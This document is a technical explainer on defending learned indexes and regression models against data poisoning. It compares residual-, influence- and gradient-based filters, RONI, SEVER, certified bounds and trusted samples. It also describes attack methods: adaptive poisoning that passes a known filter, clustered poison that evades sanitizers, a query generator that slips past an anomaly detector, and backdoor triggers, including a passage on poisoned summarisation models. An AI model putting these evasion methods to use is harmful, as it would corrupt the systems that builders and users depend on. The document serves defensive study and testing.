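A studentized residual divides a point's residual e by the typical size of a residual at that leverage:

t = e / √(s² × (1 − h)), where s² = Σeᵢ² / (N − 2).

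The correction matters because a point with high leverage pulls the line towards itself, which shrinks its own residual. A common rule flags points where t is above 3 or below −3.

Cook's distance, named after the statistician R. Dennis Cook, measures how far all the model's predictions move when one point is left out. For a line, which has two coefficients, it is

D = (t² / 2) × h / (1 − h).

A point needs both a large residual and high leverage to get a high score. In the earlier example of ordinary regression, the poisoned point with input 39 and output 1 has a Cook's distance of 1.13, and the next highest is 0.27. Neither formula needs clean data.

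Influence functions extend the idea to models that are too expensive to refit for every point. Koh and Liang applied them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). They estimate how the model's coefficients θ would change if one training point counted slightly more:

change in θ per unit of extra weight = −H⁻¹ × g.

Here g is the gradient of the point's loss, which gives the direction and rate at which that loss changes with the coefficients. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves. Multiplying the result by the gradient of the loss on a validation set estimates the point's effect on the validation error. The validation set must be clean, because otherwise the builder would be measuring how much each point helps the model predict the poisoned data.

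The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that influence functions work well for convex models, whose loss has a single valley, but are unreliable for deep networks. Fitting a least-squares line is a convex problem, so the approximation is good. It differs from exact leave-one-out refitting with fixed outputs only by a factor of 1 − h, where h is the point's leverage.

All three measures contain the point's residual as a factor, so each is close to zero for a point near the line, such as key 12. The table compares the first two, which treat the ranks as fixed, with leave-one-out refitting after renumbering. It also includes the score from SEVER, explained below.

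| Key | Studentized residual | Cook's distance | SEVER score | MSE after deleting and renumbering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.49 | 0.079 | 0.2 | 0.327 |
| 11 | −1.46 | 0.260 | 83 | 0.147 |
| 12 (poisoned) | −0.01 | 0.000004 | 0.002 | 0.128 |
| 13 | +1.43 | 0.207 | 114 | 0.144 |
| 19 | +1.30 | 0.122 | 211 | 0.331 |
| 32 | −0.95 | 0.133 | 282 | 0.422 |
| 36 | −0.44 | 0.044 | 68 | 0.355 |
| 39 | +0.49 | 0.079 | 90 | 0.327 |

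Key 12 has the least suspicious value in all three columns that use fixed ranks and the most suspicious value in the last column. A vendor who offers "influence-based" filtering for keys should therefore say whether the filter renumbers the keys after each deletion, which standard software for these measures does not do.

Recent work on influence-based detection mostly concerns other kinds of model. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses influence functions to find poison in the training data of text summarisation models. It averages each example's influence over 1,000 clean documents, keeps the 20% with the largest scores in either direction, and passes those to a second filter that examines their meaning. The method assumes that poisoned examples have an unusually large effect on the model. That is reasonable when the attacker has to teach the model a new behaviour, but shortlisting keys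 this way would leave out key 12.

### Reject On Negative Impact

Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) tests a point by adding it to a small training set and checking whether the model gets worse. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, proposed it to protect SpamBayes, a filter that learns from labelled emails. For each new email, the procedure was:

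1. Draw 20 training emails and 50 validation emails at random from the existing pool.
2. Train the filter once without the new email and once with it.
3. Count how many more validation emails the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat with five random draws, average the results, and reject the email if the average harm is too large.

Nelson and colleagues tested RONI against dictionary attacks, in which the attacker sends spam containing tens of thousands of ordinary words so that the filter learns to treat them as signs of spam. Every attack email caused the filter to misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate emails on average, while none of the 120 ordinary spam emails caused more than 4.4 extra mistakes. A threshold between these two values caught all the attack emails with no false positives.

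RONI failed against focused attacks, which use the words of one particular future email to make the filter block it. The validation emails didn't include that email, so testing on them didn't reveal the harm. Even RONI's success against dictionary attacks depended on favourable conditions, since the training set was so small that one email made up about 5% of it, and each attack email contained an entire dictionary.

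Jagielski and colleagues tested RONI on ordinary regression against their OptP attack. They kept the 50 validation points and five trials, and tried several training-set sizes from 25 upwards. On the house-price data, ridge regression with RONI had an MSE 18.11% higher than with no defence. RONI also took 15.69 seconds on average, far longer than TRIM. The researchers explain that RONI can identify only points that individually have a large effect, and each of their poisoned points had a small one. Their validation sets could also contain poison, which might make a poisoned training point appear to help.

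Poisoned keys can raise the error far more together than the sum of their individual effects. Suppose the builder trusts all 1,000 evenly spaced legitimate keys from the earlier example, which a line fits perfectly. Adding one new key a fifth of the way along the range raises the MSE from 0 to about 0.08. A hundred such increases add up to about 8, but adding a solid block of 100 keys there raises the MSE to about 830. The MSE grows with the square of the number of keys in the block, because every added key pushes the same legitimate keys further from the line. A test that adds each new key to the clean set separately therefore misses about 99% of the damage.

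The builder also can't use trusted keys to identify which new keys are legitimate. In the seven-key example, 23 of the 31 unused numbers would raise the MSE if added. A strict rule against negative impact would reject all 23, even if they came from honest users.

### SEVER

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, proposed a method that looks for groups of points pulling the model in the same direction. The gradient of a point's loss describes its pull. For ordinary regression it is the prediction error multiplied by the point's inputs, and at the fitted model the pulls of all the points balance out. If a few poisoned points hold the model away from where the others would put it, their gradients should be large and should line up. SEVER works as follows:

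1. Fit the model to all the points.
2. Calculate every point's gradient and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most, known as the top singular vector.
4. Give each point a score equal to the square of its gradient's length along that direction.
5. Remove the points with the highest scores, refit the model and repeat.

The version with a proven guarantee removes points whose scores are above a random threshold and stops when the scores are small enough. The researchers' experiments used a simpler version that removes a fixed share of the points in each of a fixed number of rounds. Neither version needs clean data, but the simpler one needs an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. The guaranteed limit on the error is proportional to the square root of the poisoned share and doesn't grow with the number of inputs. The guarantee assumes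 that the gradients of the good points don't vary too much in any direction.

The regression experiments used a synthetic set of 5,000 training points with 500 inputs and a drug-discovery set of 3,084 training points with 410 inputs. The attacker added nearly identical points, chosen to make ridge regression learn weights close to zero. The researchers tuned the attack to get past simpler filters, which removed points with unusual inputs, large losses or large gradients. They compared all the methods while varying the number of added points from 0.5% to 10% of the number of clean points.

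With 10% outliers in the drug-discovery data, SEVER had a test MSE of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other methods and 1.23 for the model trained on clean data. SEVER began to outperform the other methods at about 1.5% outliers on the synthetic data and 5.5% on the drug data. Most of the simpler filters did worse than no filter because they mainly removed good points, which gave the outliers more weight. SEVER's error stayed fairly small even when the researchers tuned the attack against it.

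This is good evidence that SEVER can find coordinated poison in data with many inputs, but the method also discarded many legitimate points. Each of the four rounds removed a share of the data equal to half the outlier rate, so SEVER discarded about twice as many points as the attacker had added, and at least about half of the discarded points were legitimate. A regression model can often do without them, but an index would lose those records.

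On keys, SEVER has the same weakness as the other measures based on residuals. A point's score can't exceed the square of its gradient's length, and key 12 has almost no gradient because the line passes almost exactly through it. Key 32, which is legitimate, gets the highest score. Scaling the keys differently can change which legitimate key scores highest, but it can't give key 12 a high score. SEVER's guarantee doesn't help either, because it assumes that the good points keep their original outputs.

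### How groups of points defeat one-at-a-time checks

Several poisoned points can mask one another, so removing any one of them changes little. They can also distort the model so much that legitimate points look bad, which is called swamping. Both can happen in ordinary regression. The next table shows the effect of adding one, two or three copies of a poisoned point (input 39, output 1) to the seven legitimate points. It compares the poisoned point with the legitimate point that has the same input but output 7.

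| Copies of the poisoned point | Studentized residual of each copy | Studentized residual of the legitimate point (39, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.40 | +1.18 |
| 2 | −1.57 | +1.43 |
| 3 | −1.21 | +1.61 |

Each extra copy pulls the line closer to the poison and further from the legitimate point. With three copies, the legitimate point has the largest studentized residual in the set.

*Backdoor attacks in federated learning with regression* (Simonov, 2024), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, shows a similar decline. A backdoor attack makes the model give wrong predictions only for inputs with a certain pattern, called the trigger. Simonov chose a range of input values as the trigger and changed the outputs of some training points in that range, either to the highest output in the data or to a less extreme value. The defence removed every point whose studentized residual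 was above 3 or below −3.

Simonov measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged points that are poisoned with the share of poisoned points that the filter flags. A perfect filter scores 1. On the warfarin data, with outputs changed to the maximum, the score was 0.98 when 2.86% of the data was poisoned, 0.79 at 3.63% and 0.70 at 6.88%. On the house data, it peaked at 0.97 and fell to 0.87 at 6.43%. Simonov attributes the decline to the model increasingly fitting the poisoned points as their number grows, which shrinks their residuals. The scores don't show how much of the decline came from missing poisoned points and how much from flagging legitimate ones. The attack moved outputs far from their true values, which makes the poisoned points easier to detect than a poisoned key whose rank fits the line.

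Removing points over several rounds can reduce masking. When Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on spam filtering with 3% outliers, the error was still as high as 13.53% after two rounds. The first model classified some of the outliers correctly, so they had no gradient and a score of zero. SEVER could detect them only after it had removed other outliers. With a third round, the error was at most 7.4% for each of the six attacks that had caused this problem.

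More rounds don't help if the first model is already closer to the poison than to the legitimate data. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, tested several defences on four regression data sets. SEVER, TRIM and Proda mostly did well with little poison and worse with a lot. Even against an attack not designed to evade detection, some defences helped only when poison made up less than about 15% of the data, and made the model worse above that. The researchers suspect that beyond some poisoning rate, the legitimate points have larger errors or gradients than the poison.

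They also tested DUTI, which looks for the training points that most affect the error on a small set of trusted data. DUTI generally did well, but poorly on the Boston housing data. Trusted data helps against masking because the attacker can't change the standard the builder uses to judge each point. For keys, however, the trusted points would need correct ranks, and a key's rank depends on which other keys are legitimate.

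Both problems are likely with attacks on keys because the strongest attacks pack the poisoned keys into blocks. In the set with 1,000 evenly spaced keys and a block of 100 poisoned ones, deleting one poisoned key and renumbering the rest lowers the MSE from about 830 to about 816, or 2%. The block as a whole causes almost all the error, so this small drop is an example of masking. About 30 legitimate keys on either side of the block have at least 90% as much effect as a poisoned key, so a threshold slightly too low would flag them all.

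Small blocks give mixed results. When the attacker adds 37 and 38, the strongest pair in the seven-key example, repeated leave-one-out deletion correctly removes 37 and then 38. When the attacker adds 12 and 10, the pair that the greedy attack chooses, the method first deletes the legitimate key 11, because that lowers the MSE to 0.265, compared with 0.267 for deleting 12. It then deletes 12, which lowers the MSE to 0.114. This is below the original 0.128, even though 10 is still in the array and the record for 11 is gone.

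A builder could try deleting whole runs of neighbouring keys instead of single ones. In the larger example, deleting the whole block would reduce the MSE from 830 to almost zero, so its keys could no longer mask one another. But the builder would have to choose which runs to test, and deleting a run would also delete every legitimate key in it.

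## Testing a filter against an attacker who knows it

A vendor can report the share of poisoned points that any of these checks removes from a published attack, but that share is a poor predictor of how well the check will work against the next attack. An adaptive attacker, who knows which filter the builder uses, will choose only points that the filter accepts, and any usable filter has to accept points in most of the regions where legitimate points lie.

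Suppose the builder trusts the seven keys and rejects any new key within a set distance of one of them. A distance of 1 is enough to reject every key the greedy attack could add first, including 12, so the MSE stays at 0.128 and the filter scores 100%. But an attacker who knows the rule adds 34 instead.

| New keys the filter rejects | Share of unused numbers rejected | Most harmful accepted key | MSE after adding it |
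|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 12 | 0.298 |
| within 1 of a trusted key | 35% | 34 | 0.269 |
| within 2 of a trusted key | 58% | 8 | 0.217 |

Both filters stop key 12 completely. The informed attacker still gets 83% of the added error past the first filter and 52% past the second. The second filter also rejects more than half of the numbers an honest user might submit.

The attacker's problem is to

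maximise E(A(D ∪ P)) over all sets P of at most p points,

where D is the clean data, P is the poison, A(D ∪ P) is what the filter keeps and E is the error of the model fitted to it. If the builder fixes the rule in advance, the accepted points form a fixed region F, and the attacker looks for the most harmful P inside F.

Adapting the attack to the filter takes hardly more work for a single poisoned key. The MSE never peaks in the middle of a gap, so the attacker only has to check the ends of each stretch the filter accepts, instead of the ends of each gap.

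### A ceiling on the damage

Trying out attacks shows only how much damage those attacks do. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated a limit on what any attack could do to a given filter. They worked with classifiers, which sort inputs into classes, and used two filters based on the centre of each class, meaning the average of its points:

- The sphere filter keeps a point x if ‖x − μ‖ ≤ r, where μ is the centre of its own class.
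- The slab filter keeps it if |(x − μ) · (μ − μ′)| ≤ s, where μ′ is the centre of the other class. This measures how far the point lies from its centre along the line joining the two centres.

The limit rests on two assumptions and one inequality. The researchers assume that the training set is large enough for the loss on clean training data to match the loss on new data. They also assume that the filter discards no clean points that matter much to the model. The inequality is that adding the poisoned points' losses can only increase the total, because no loss is negative. The worst loss that any attack can cause is then at most about

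U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any accepted point),

where θ is any model at all and ε is the poisoning rate. A badly chosen θ gives a uselessly high limit, so the method searches for a good one. It finds the accepted point that the current model fits worst, adds that point to a candidate attack, adjusts the model and repeats. The search therefore produces a limit and an actual attack together, and the gap between them shows how tight the limit is.

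The first tests gave the filters the true class centres, which no real builder would know. On MNIST-1-7, a set of handwritten ones and sevens, and Dogfish, a set of photographs of dogs and fish, the error was at most 4% for every attack tried, even with 30% poison. The calculated upper limits on the error were 7% and 10%, respectively. On IMDB, a set of film reviews that the model sorts into positive and negative, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, which gives the attacker many ways to make poison that passes the filter.

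### Filters that the attacker can move

A builder who lacks the true centres can estimate them from the data, but the data includes the poison. When Steinhardt and colleagues switched to estimated centres, 30% poison raised the error on MNIST-1-7 from 1% to 40%, and on Dogfish from 1% to 22%. Both datasets were still safe at 5% poison or less.

The attack on MNIST-1-7 put almost all its points in one place. This shifted the estimated centre of their class towards them, which rotated the slab. The filter then accepted points far outside the region it had originally accepted.

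The same thing can happen to a simple range rule on keys. The seven legitimate keys have a mean of 21.7 and a standard deviation of 13.1, so a rule that accepts keys within two standard deviations of the mean has an upper limit of about 48. This limit rejects an attacker's keys of 100, 101 and 102. But if the builder recalculates the limit from all ten keys, it rises to about 121, all three poisoned keys pass, and the MSE climbs to 1.10. A single poisoned key of 100 would still be rejected, because it raises the recalculated limit only to about 89.

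*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) assumes that the defender sets up the filter on clean initial data, so an attacker who knows the rule and its threshold still can't change either. A builder who wants the same protection needs to keep a trusted sample and never update the filter from unvetted submissions.

### Five filters and a cluster of poison

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2022; first posted in 2018) extended the test to five filters, including the sphere and the slab. The other three scored each point by its training loss, its distance from its nearest neighbours, or how poorly the data's main directions of variation account for it. Each filter discarded the most anomalous 5% of each class.

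The attacker added 3% poison, which was fewer points than the filters discarded in total. The error still rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam-detection set and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, though it barely rose on MNIST-1-7. Older attacks that didn't account for the filters failed against them, so a builder who had tested only those attacks would have concluded that the filters worked.

Koh and colleagues treated the attack as the constrained problem described above. Solving it exactly takes too much computation, because the attacker would have to refit the model for every candidate set of poisoned points, so they developed three approximate attacks. They also placed the poisoned points close together. Points in a cluster are one another's nearest neighbours, so a distance check does not flag them as isolated. A cluster also shifts estimated centres and directions towards itself, and a model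 will often fit a cluster when it would not have fit a single point, which lowers the training loss of every point in the cluster.

Attackers who poison classifiers cluster their points partly to evade filters. With keys, the most damaging sets of poisoned keys are packed into blocks anyway, so the attacker gets the same protection against these filters without doing less damage.

### What carries over to regression

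Both studies concern classifiers, and their error rates don't transfer to regression. The sphere and slab filters don't transfer in their original form either, because ordinary regression has no classes. Müller and colleagues left both filters out of their regression tests, citing the successful attack on IMDB.

The method for calculating a limit carries over to ordinary regression, as long as the accepted region is bounded. Suppose the builder starts with the seven points with fixed outputs and accepts one new point with an input from 2 to 39 and an output from 1 to 7. A line with slope 0.076 through the mean point has an MSE of 1.08 on the clean data, and its largest squared error on any accepted point is 20.2. The limit is therefore 1.08 + 20.2/7 = 3.97. The worst accepted point, with input 2 and output 7, raises the MSE on the seven points to only 1.23. The limit is loose in such a small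 set because it includes the poisoned point's own error, but it holds for any point the builder accepts.

It also shows how much a fixed filter can help in ordinary regression. If the builder accepts only points within 1 of the trusted line, the worst accepted point raises the MSE from 0.128 to just 0.159.

On keys, the same filter accepts 12, and the MSE on the seven legitimate keys rises to 0.341. The calculation of U(θ) fails here because it doesn't account for the shift in ranks. A builder who wants a limit needs one designed for keys, such as the upper bound by Sato and colleagues.

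The warning about estimated filters and the main lesson for testing apply to both kinds of data. The lesson is that a test must let the attacker see the filter before choosing the poison.

### Poisoned queries that look ordinary

Attackers can also poison the learned models that databases use to plan queries. Before running a query, a database estimates how many rows the query will return and uses the estimate to choose an efficient plan. *PACE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attacked neural networks that learn to make these estimates from past queries. This is a regression problem, with an encoded query as the input and its row count as the output.

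The attacker runs queries, and the model later trains on them and their true row counts. As with keys, the attacker chooses only the input, and every poisoned example has a correct output, so a check for wrong outputs would find nothing. Unlike a new key, a new query doesn't change the outputs of the other examples.

The attacker can't see inside the model but can ask the database for its estimates. The attack has three stages:

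1. Train six candidate models, find the one that behaves most like the target, and train it further to imitate the target.
2. Train a generator that turns random numbers into queries. In each round, update the imitation with the generated queries, measure its error on a set of test queries, and adjust the generator to increase that error.
3. Run the finished generator's queries on the real database and wait for the model to update.

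The second stage includes an anomaly detector to keep the queries inconspicuous. The detector is a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct ordinary past queries. It flags queries it reconstructs badly, and the training pushes the generator away from them. In effect, the attacker is solving the constrained problem with a filter the attacker built in place of the defender's.

Zhang and colleagues measure accuracy by the Q-error, the larger of the estimated and true counts divided by the smaller. The attack made the estimates 178 times less accurate and the database 10 times slower. In one example, the average Q-error rose from 11.1 to 2,658 and the running time from 560 to 2,412 seconds. As with learned indexes, running time grew much less than the error.

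The poisoned queries were also 72% closer to normal than those from a simpler version of the attack, as measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which quantifies how much two distributions differ. A defender can't work out from this figure how many poisoned queries a different detector would catch or how many ordinary ones it would flag. The detector also needs past queries to learn from, which doesn't fit well with the paper's assumption that the attacker can't see the model's training queries.

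### Stealthy attacks on ordinary regression

The most relevant recent test on regression is by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, whose results for DUTI and for high poisoning rates came up earlier. Their attacker weighs damage against stealth by maximising

α × (error on clean validation data) − (1 − α) × (risk of detection).

With α = 1, the attacker cares only about damage, and with α = 0.1 mostly about stealth. The researchers rescale the two terms so that neither swamps the other. For a single point at distance d from the clean line, the risk is proportional to (d² − σ²)², where σ is the typical residual of the clean data. It is therefore lowest for points about one typical residual above or below the line, where many legitimate points also lie. (The paper describes this as a penalty on points near those two bounds, but the formula has the opposite effect.)

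Attacks with lower values of α did less damage to an unprotected model but got past the defences more easily. At α = 0.1, the linear models had a larger error with most of the defences than with none. The defences did even worse overall for neural networks trained on the loan data.

The attacker in these tests knew the training data and the model but not the defence, so the attack was not fully adaptive. An attacker who knew the exact rule could do at least as well. The researchers who tested SEVER in 2018 went further and tuned the attack against SEVER itself.

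Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also propose a defence, BayesClean, which fits a Bayesian linear model and rejects points that fall outside the range of uncertainty around its predictions. The builder doesn't have to guess the poisoning rate. When poison conflicts with the clean data, the range widens, so BayesClean discards fewer legitimate points than a method with a fixed quota might. In a synthetic example, TRIM began to miss poison when the poisoning rate reached about 24%, even though it was given the exact number of poisoned points, while BayesClean still worked at 30%. On the real data sets, BayesClean beat most other defences once poison exceeded 20% to 30%.

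These results are promising for heavily poisoned regression data, but the attacks were not designed to evade BayesClean. The range depends on the poisoned data, so an attacker who knows the filter could try to widen the range first and then add poison that falls within it. On keys, BayesClean would have the same trouble as other residual-based filters.

### A test procedure

A builder can use the following procedure to test a filter, or ask a vendor for its results:

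1. Set the threshold on clean data, then leave it alone.
2. Run the filter on clean data that played no part in setting the threshold, and count the false positives.
3. Give the attacker the filter's code and threshold, and let the attacker look for the most harmful points that pass.
4. Repeat the attack at several poisoning rates, including very low ones.
5. As a control, add the same number of real keys instead of poisoned ones.
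6. For every run, report the error with and without the filter, the poisoned keys caught and the legitimate keys flagged.

The clean sample in the second step has to be large. If a filter flags none of 1,000 clean keys, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the filter would flag about 600,000 legitimate records in an index of 200 million keys.

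For the third step, a good starting point is the greedy attack, restricted to keys that the filter accepts. If the filter checks the whole set, as a run-length check does, each added key can change which others it will accept, so the attacker has to rerun the filter in every round. The greedy attack may then be far from the best one. The tester should also try spreading the poison over a region and sending it in small batches. A filter that withstands these attacks may still fail against a better one, but the result is much more informative than a score against poison chosen without knowledge of the filter.

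Varying the rate matters because filters can fail at either end. At high rates, the poison can shift the model or the filter itself, as it did with the estimated class centres. At low rates, false positives outnumber the poisoned keys the filter catches. Suppose a set has 10,000 legitimate keys and 100 poisoned ones, a rate of 1%, and a filter catches 90% of the poison and wrongly flags 5% of the legitimate keys. It flags 90 poisoned keys and 500 legitimate ones, or more than five legitimate keys for each poisoned one. In general, the number of legitimate keys flagged per poisoned key caught is

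(false-positive rate) / (detection rate × poisoning rate).

| Legitimate keys | Poisoned keys | Poisoned keys flagged | Legitimate keys flagged | Share of flagged keys that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 500 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 500 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% |

The filter's error rates are the same in every row. A vendor who tests it on equal numbers of poisoned and legitimate keys can truthfully report that 95% of the flagged keys were poisoned, but a builder who expects 1% of keys to be poisoned should expect 85% of the flagged keys to be legitimate. If 1% of keys are poisoned, the filter needs a false-positive rate of 0.9% or less to flag no more legitimate keys than poisoned ones.

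The control separates the harm done by the attacker from the effect of adding any new key. In the seven-key example, adding 12 raises the MSE by 0.170, while adding a random unused number raises it by 0.061 on average, so about a third of the increase would be normal for any new key. By the same standard, the filter that rejects keys within 2 of a trusted one does better than it first appeared to. The worst key it accepts gives an MSE of 0.217, not far above the 0.189 expected from a random key. The filter's main weakness is the number of legitimate keys it rejects.

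Real keys make a better control than random numbers. A builder with 1,100 trusted keys could set up the filter on 1,000 of them, then test it once with the other 100 added and once with 100 poisoned keys added instead. Some of those 100 trusted keys should come from a single source or period, such as the customers of a newly opened branch, because legitimate keys that arrive together often have neighbouring values. A crowding check that passes 100 random numbers might flag all the keys from that branch.

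## When the data alone cannot show which keys are poisoned

Honest customers and an attacker can produce exactly the same keys. When they do, no check on the values can tell the two cases apart, however many keys there are. A crowding check may therefore flag every key from a newly opened branch even if it is well tuned.

### Two clean distributions behind the same data

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed a model of contaminated data as a mixture:

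observed data = (1 − ε) × P + ε × Q.

P is the distribution of the clean data, Q is any distribution the attacker chooses, and ε is the poisoned share of the whole set. With 1,000 legitimate keys and 100 poisoned ones, ε is 100/1,100, or 9.1%.

The builder sees only the mixture and has to work back to P. Whether that is possible depends on how much the candidates for P differ. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of values B:

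TV(P₁, P₂) = max over B of |P₁(B) − P₂(B)|.

The total variation distance between P₁ and P₂ is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) and *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) both show that an attacker can make P₁ and P₂ produce the same observed data if this distance is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is the poisoning rate.

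To prove this, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of each value under the two distributions, and suppose their distance t equals ε/(1 − ε).

1. If P₁ is the clean distribution, the attacker adds points only at values where p₂ is larger than p₁, in proportion to the difference. These differences add up to t, so the poison has probability (p₂ − p₁)/t at each such value.
2. Since ε/t = 1 − ε, the observed probability at those values is (1 − ε)p₁ + (1 − ε)(p₂ − p₁) = (1 − ε)p₂. Everywhere else it is (1 − ε)p₁. The observed data therefore follow (1 − ε) times the larger of p₁ and p₂.
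3. If P₂ is the clean distribution, the attacker does the same with p₁ and p₂ swapped. The observed data again follow (1 − ε) times the larger of the two.

If the distance is below the limit, the attacker needs less poison and can draw the rest from the clean distribution, where it changes nothing.

Any test that uses only the data is equally likely to answer "P₁" in both cases, so it does no better than a coin toss. Collecting more data doesn't help. Any estimate of the clean distribution must also be at least t/2 away from either P₁ or P₂. (*Robustly Learning a Gaussian* gives the unavoidable error as the full t, but an estimate halfway between the two is only t/2 from each.)

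Huber's attacker chooses a distribution without seeing the individual legitimate keys, so it is weaker than the attacker in the earlier sections. An attacker who sees those keys can only make the builder's task harder.

### Honest blocks and poisoned blocks

Suppose a builder receives 1,000 keys scattered evenly over a range of 100,000 numbers, plus a block of 100 consecutive keys a fifth of the way through that range. An attacker may have added the block, or a company may have opened a branch and given its customers these numbers, in which case all 1,100 keys are legitimate. The builder sees the same keys either way, and the two possible clean distributions are about 9.1% apart, below the 10% limit.

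Now suppose there is a second solid block of 100 keys, four-fifths of the way along. One block belongs to the new branch and the other to the attacker. The poisoned share is 100/1,200, so the limit is 1/11, and the two possible clean distributions are exactly that far apart. Because the blocks are mirror images, even deleting whole runs and refitting can't separate them. The MSE falls from about 920 to about 830 whichever block the builder deletes. A filter that must delete one block will delete the branch's keys half the time.

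The eight-key example has the same problem. Any of the six keys between 2 and 39 could be the one the attacker added, or all eight could be legitimate. Leave-one-out refitting picks 12 only because it assumes that clean keys lie close to a straight line.

Jue notes that skewed keys from ordinary growth or a data migration can concentrate in a narrow part of the index, much as an attacker's keys can. Jue suggests that some of the slowdown earlier studies blamed on attacks may therefore come from the learned model's sensitivity to skewed data, but doesn't measure how often this happens.

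The limit still allows checks that assume something about the clean data. Chen and colleagues show that the unavoidable error depends on how different two permitted clean distributions can be while staying within ε/(1 − ε) of each other. If the builder permits fewer distributions, the error shrinks. For example, if the clean data are known to follow a normal distribution with a known spread, an attacker who controls 10% of the data can hide a shift in the mean of only about 0.14 standard deviations.

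A run-length check similarly relies on legitimate keys being scattered at random, which the builder can't assume if a new branch may have opened.

### The same problem in image classifiers

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument about image classifiers in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. In the backdoor attacks they studied, the attacker adds a trigger to a picture. They argue that without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a trigger from an ordinary feature of the images.

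They demonstrated this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. The trained model was more likely to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. But a photograph of a cat in a hat is plausible and its label is correct, so it isn't clear that a detector should flag it. They also found a trigger nobody had planted. Adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a model trained on the original data answer "tennis ball".

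Every defence therefore depends on an assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues identify four in earlier work:

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples look different inside the network | The attacker knows the defence and makes them look alike |
| The trigger is small or has a simple form | The trigger is a natural object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones | The attacker poisons images without changing their labels |
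| Features shared by many examples are enough for good accuracy | The model also needs rare features, as it often does with real data |

One proposal is to assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature's strength is how much adding one more training example with that feature changes the model's output on examples that have it. If some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better backdoor, and there would be no reason for a defence to flag the trigger first.

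To test this, they trained 100,000 models for each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, with 1.5% to 10% of the training images poisoned. They normally trained each model on a random half of the data. They then removed the examples that seemed to carry the strongest feature, usually 10% of the set, and retrained. Accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 11–76% to 83–85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

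The assumption failed at first in one of the attacks with 5% poison. Half of the data already contained enough triggers for the model to learn the backdoor fully, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead fixed this. An earlier defence, which assumes that poison doesn't help with clean examples, did slightly better in six of the eight tests but much worse in one.

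These results show that a well-chosen assumption can make detection work. The method is less suitable for an index, because removing 10% of the data to catch 1.5% poison means at least 85% of the removed examples are legitimate. The strongest-feature assumption also can't show which of the two blocks is poisoned, because both affect the fit equally.

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) treat detection as a statistical test and reach a similar conclusion. They prove that unless the data can take only very few values, a detector that knows nothing about the attacker cannot work against every attack. They add that detectors can still work in specific settings, as several published ones do.

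### What a trusted sample adds

With a trusted sample, a builder can see what clean data look like. In the two-block example, about one legitimate key in eleven belongs to the branch, so a random sample of 110 trusted keys would contain about 10 from the branch's block and none from the attacker's.

A more general check compares the CDF of the trusted sample with that of the full set. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far a random sample's CDF can stray by chance. For n keys, the probability that it differs from the true CDF by more than d anywhere is at most

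2 × exp(−2 × n × d²).

Setting this to 5% gives n = ln(40) / (2 × d²), or about 1.84/d². A builder that raises an alarm only when the two CDFs differ by more than d will then get false alarms on at most 5% of clean sets.

To see how large a gap the poison opens, suppose the attacker puts all of it in one narrow block at the median of the legitimate keys. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the block holds 9.1% of the full set, so the CDF jumps there from 45.5% to 54.5%. The clean CDF is 50% at that point, which leaves a gap of about 4.5 percentage points on each side. Chance errors in the trusted sample can't hide both gaps, because an error that narrows one widens the other.

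| Poisoning rate | Gap at the median | Trusted keys needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.3 points | about 270 |
| 10% | 4.5 points | about 900 |
| 5% | 2.4 points | about 3,300 |
| 1% | 0.5 points | about 75,000 |

These sample sizes are calculated from the inequality and are not a published result for learned indexes. The calculation ignores chance variation in the full set, which is reasonable only if that set is much larger than the sample. If the full set had a million keys, for example, the last sample size would rise to roughly 81,000.

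The median is the best place to hide a single block, since the larger of the two gaps is wider anywhere else. An attacker can hide the poison better by splitting it into two equal blocks, a quarter and three-quarters of the way through the keys. This halves the gap and raises the number of trusted keys needed at a 10% rate to about 3,600, but it also weakens the attack. In the set of 1,000 evenly spaced keys, 100 poisoned keys raise the MSE to about 640 as one block at the median, but only to about 200 as two blocks.

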